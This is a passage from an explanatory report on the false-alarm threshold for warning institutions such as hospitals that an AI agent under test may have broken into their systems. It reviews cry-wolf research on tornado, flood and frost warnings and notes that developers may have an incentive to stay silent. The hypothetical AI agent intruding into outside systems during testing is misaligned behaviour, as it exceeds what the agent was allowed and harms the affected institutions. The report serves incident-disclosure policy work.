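The tester expects to lose 3.5 units on average from a false alarm, so even a perfect check could save only that much. Such a check is therefore not worth waiting for if it takes more than about two hours and 20 minutes. If the tester thought the chance of a real intrusion was 60%, the limit would be 40 minutes. Running the test another 27 times would probably take longer than that and would not be a perfect check. The tester can keep checking after sending the notice.

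### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

A false alarm may also make people less attentive to the next warning. Researchers often call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it mainly in weather forecasting. If the effect is large, F in the sending rule should be much higher.

Tornado warnings are a useful test because about three quarters of US warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 onwards in places with different false alarm rates, and found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common. But casualty figures do not record what people did when they heard the warning.

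For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 weather events and compared their answers with the false alarm rate in their county. For each extra percentage point in that rate, the odds that someone had taken protective action were about 2% lower. A ten-point increase would lower the odds by about 18%, which would reduce the share of people who act from, for example, 80% to about 77%. The effect on taking shelter was larger.

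Oddly, people's own impression of how often false alarms happened did not predict what they did. Nearly two thirds thought there were hardly any. Trainor and colleagues urged considerable caution about their result. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and people in counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such effect. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they had acted on a past warning. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. 58% agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, although 44% also agreed that they would be more critical of them.

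These results do not rule out a cry-wolf effect. On average, about 88% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. With so few low false-alarm rates for comparison, Lim and colleagues could easily have missed an effect. They also relied on people's memories of how they had responded.

*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* covers 419 residents of Chiba, Japan, who had received a heavy rain warning in 2023. The researchers found no significant difference in protective action between residents who thought false alarms were common and those who did not, after adjusting for other differences between the two groups. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, but probably not a general refusal to heed warnings.

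Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer that followed this rule recommended salting on 45 nights, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 29 of them.

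Raising the computer's warning threshold to a 30% chance of frost reduced its false alarm rate only from 64% to 60%, and participants did not follow its advice more often or make significantly better decisions. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions. To keep the rate very low, the computer must give no warning on many nights when frost is fairly likely. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were told the probability of frost than when the threshold was changed.

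The salting experiment also shows why a sender should expect false alarms even if it follows the rule perfectly. With a threshold of 9%, about ten out of eleven reports that only just qualify will be false. A hospital that knows this in advance is less likely to think the sender is careless.

In Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, British participants decided how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. One group saw false alarms in about half of the first nine rounds, compared with about one in eight for the group with accurate forecasts. The false-alarm group later paid less for protection when they received a warning, though the stated probability had a much larger effect on what they paid. Participants who had experienced missed alarms later paid more for protection, with or without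 a warning.

The wording of the warning matters too. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a game in which players could pay to avoid a possible loss. Plain recommendations to take unusual precautions were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than stated probabilities, because they sounded falsely certain. Combining a recommendation with a probability kept most of the benefits of each. The tester could combine the two by writing, "We think there is about a one in three chance that the agent got in. Please search your records for this address."

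People also disagree about what a false alarm is. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports that most of 997 people surveyed in southern Japan counted a warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level or overflowed. A hospital might similarly consider the warning justified if it found failed login attempts, even though the agent never got in. The sender should therefore explain afterwards what it saw and why it sent the warning. According to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), openness can reduce scepticism about the message and the sender.

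Repeated false alarms can still do serious damage. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington state, the alarm went off by mistake so often that residents stopped evacuating. According to Nautilus' *Crying wolf in an age of alarms*, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else came. Evacuating takes far more effort than searching server records, so a hospital would probably tolerate more false alarms, but not an unlimited number.

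The cry-wolf effect seems real but usually modest, at least among the households and experimental participants in these studies. None of the studies tested cyber response teams or foreign ministries. Their staff can check a technical claim more easily than a family can check a tornado warning, but they may also be more suspicious of the sender.

A small loss of trust can still change the threshold if it lasts. Suppose a false alarm makes C three percentage points less likely to act on the next true warning, and that acting on it would prevent 50 units of harm. That adds 1.5 to F and raises the threshold in the urgent case from 9% to 11.5%. If the same loss of trust affects ten later true warnings, it adds 15 to F and raises the threshold to 29%. An institute that sends warnings every week should therefore be more selective than one that sends them once a year.

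### What does the rule leave out?

The rule treats each report as though it were the only one. If a developer reviewing its old test runs finds 100 possible intrusions in country C, each with a 10% chance of being real, all of them pass the 9% threshold. But if C's team can check only 20 a day, it will probably find about two of the ten or so real ones on the first day, and will need five days to check them all.

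If an early notice is useful only on the first day, each report has a one in five chance of being read in time. The average B falls from 50 to 10, and the threshold rises to 33%. The right threshold for one report therefore depends on how many others are waiting, which the sender may not know. C could help by telling senders how many reports it can handle. The developer could put the reports with the highest estimates of p and the most urgent harm first.

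The sender also does not control F, the harm done by a false alarm. A nervous hospital might shut down its whole network after a message that asked it only to search its records. If that raised F from 4 to 40, the threshold in the urgent case would be 45%. Overreacting would also do harm if the report were true. A sender that knows a recipient tends to panic should say which actions are unnecessary, and perhaps phone instead of writing. It should be more reluctant to conclude that the recipient is better off not knowing.

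The most serious problem is that whoever applies the rule may benefit from staying silent. The rule includes harm to everyone, but a developer may care mainly about its own losses. If it would bear only 1 of the 50 units of harm but all the losses from a false alarm and from exposure, its own threshold would be 5/6, or 83%. If the embarrassment of a true report would also hurt the developer more than its share of the harm, and nobody else was likely to discover the incident, no level of certainty would make reporting worthwhile for it.

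More accurate estimates would not solve this, because the developer could estimate everything correctly and still stay silent. One remedy is to have someone with less to lose apply the rule, such as a government official who receives the developer's alerts. Another is to give several people a way to report. Wei and Heim point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight separate voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. If an AI developer's engineers, its outside testers and the affected hospitals could all report the same incident, the company's executives would be less likely to stop the warning by staying silent.
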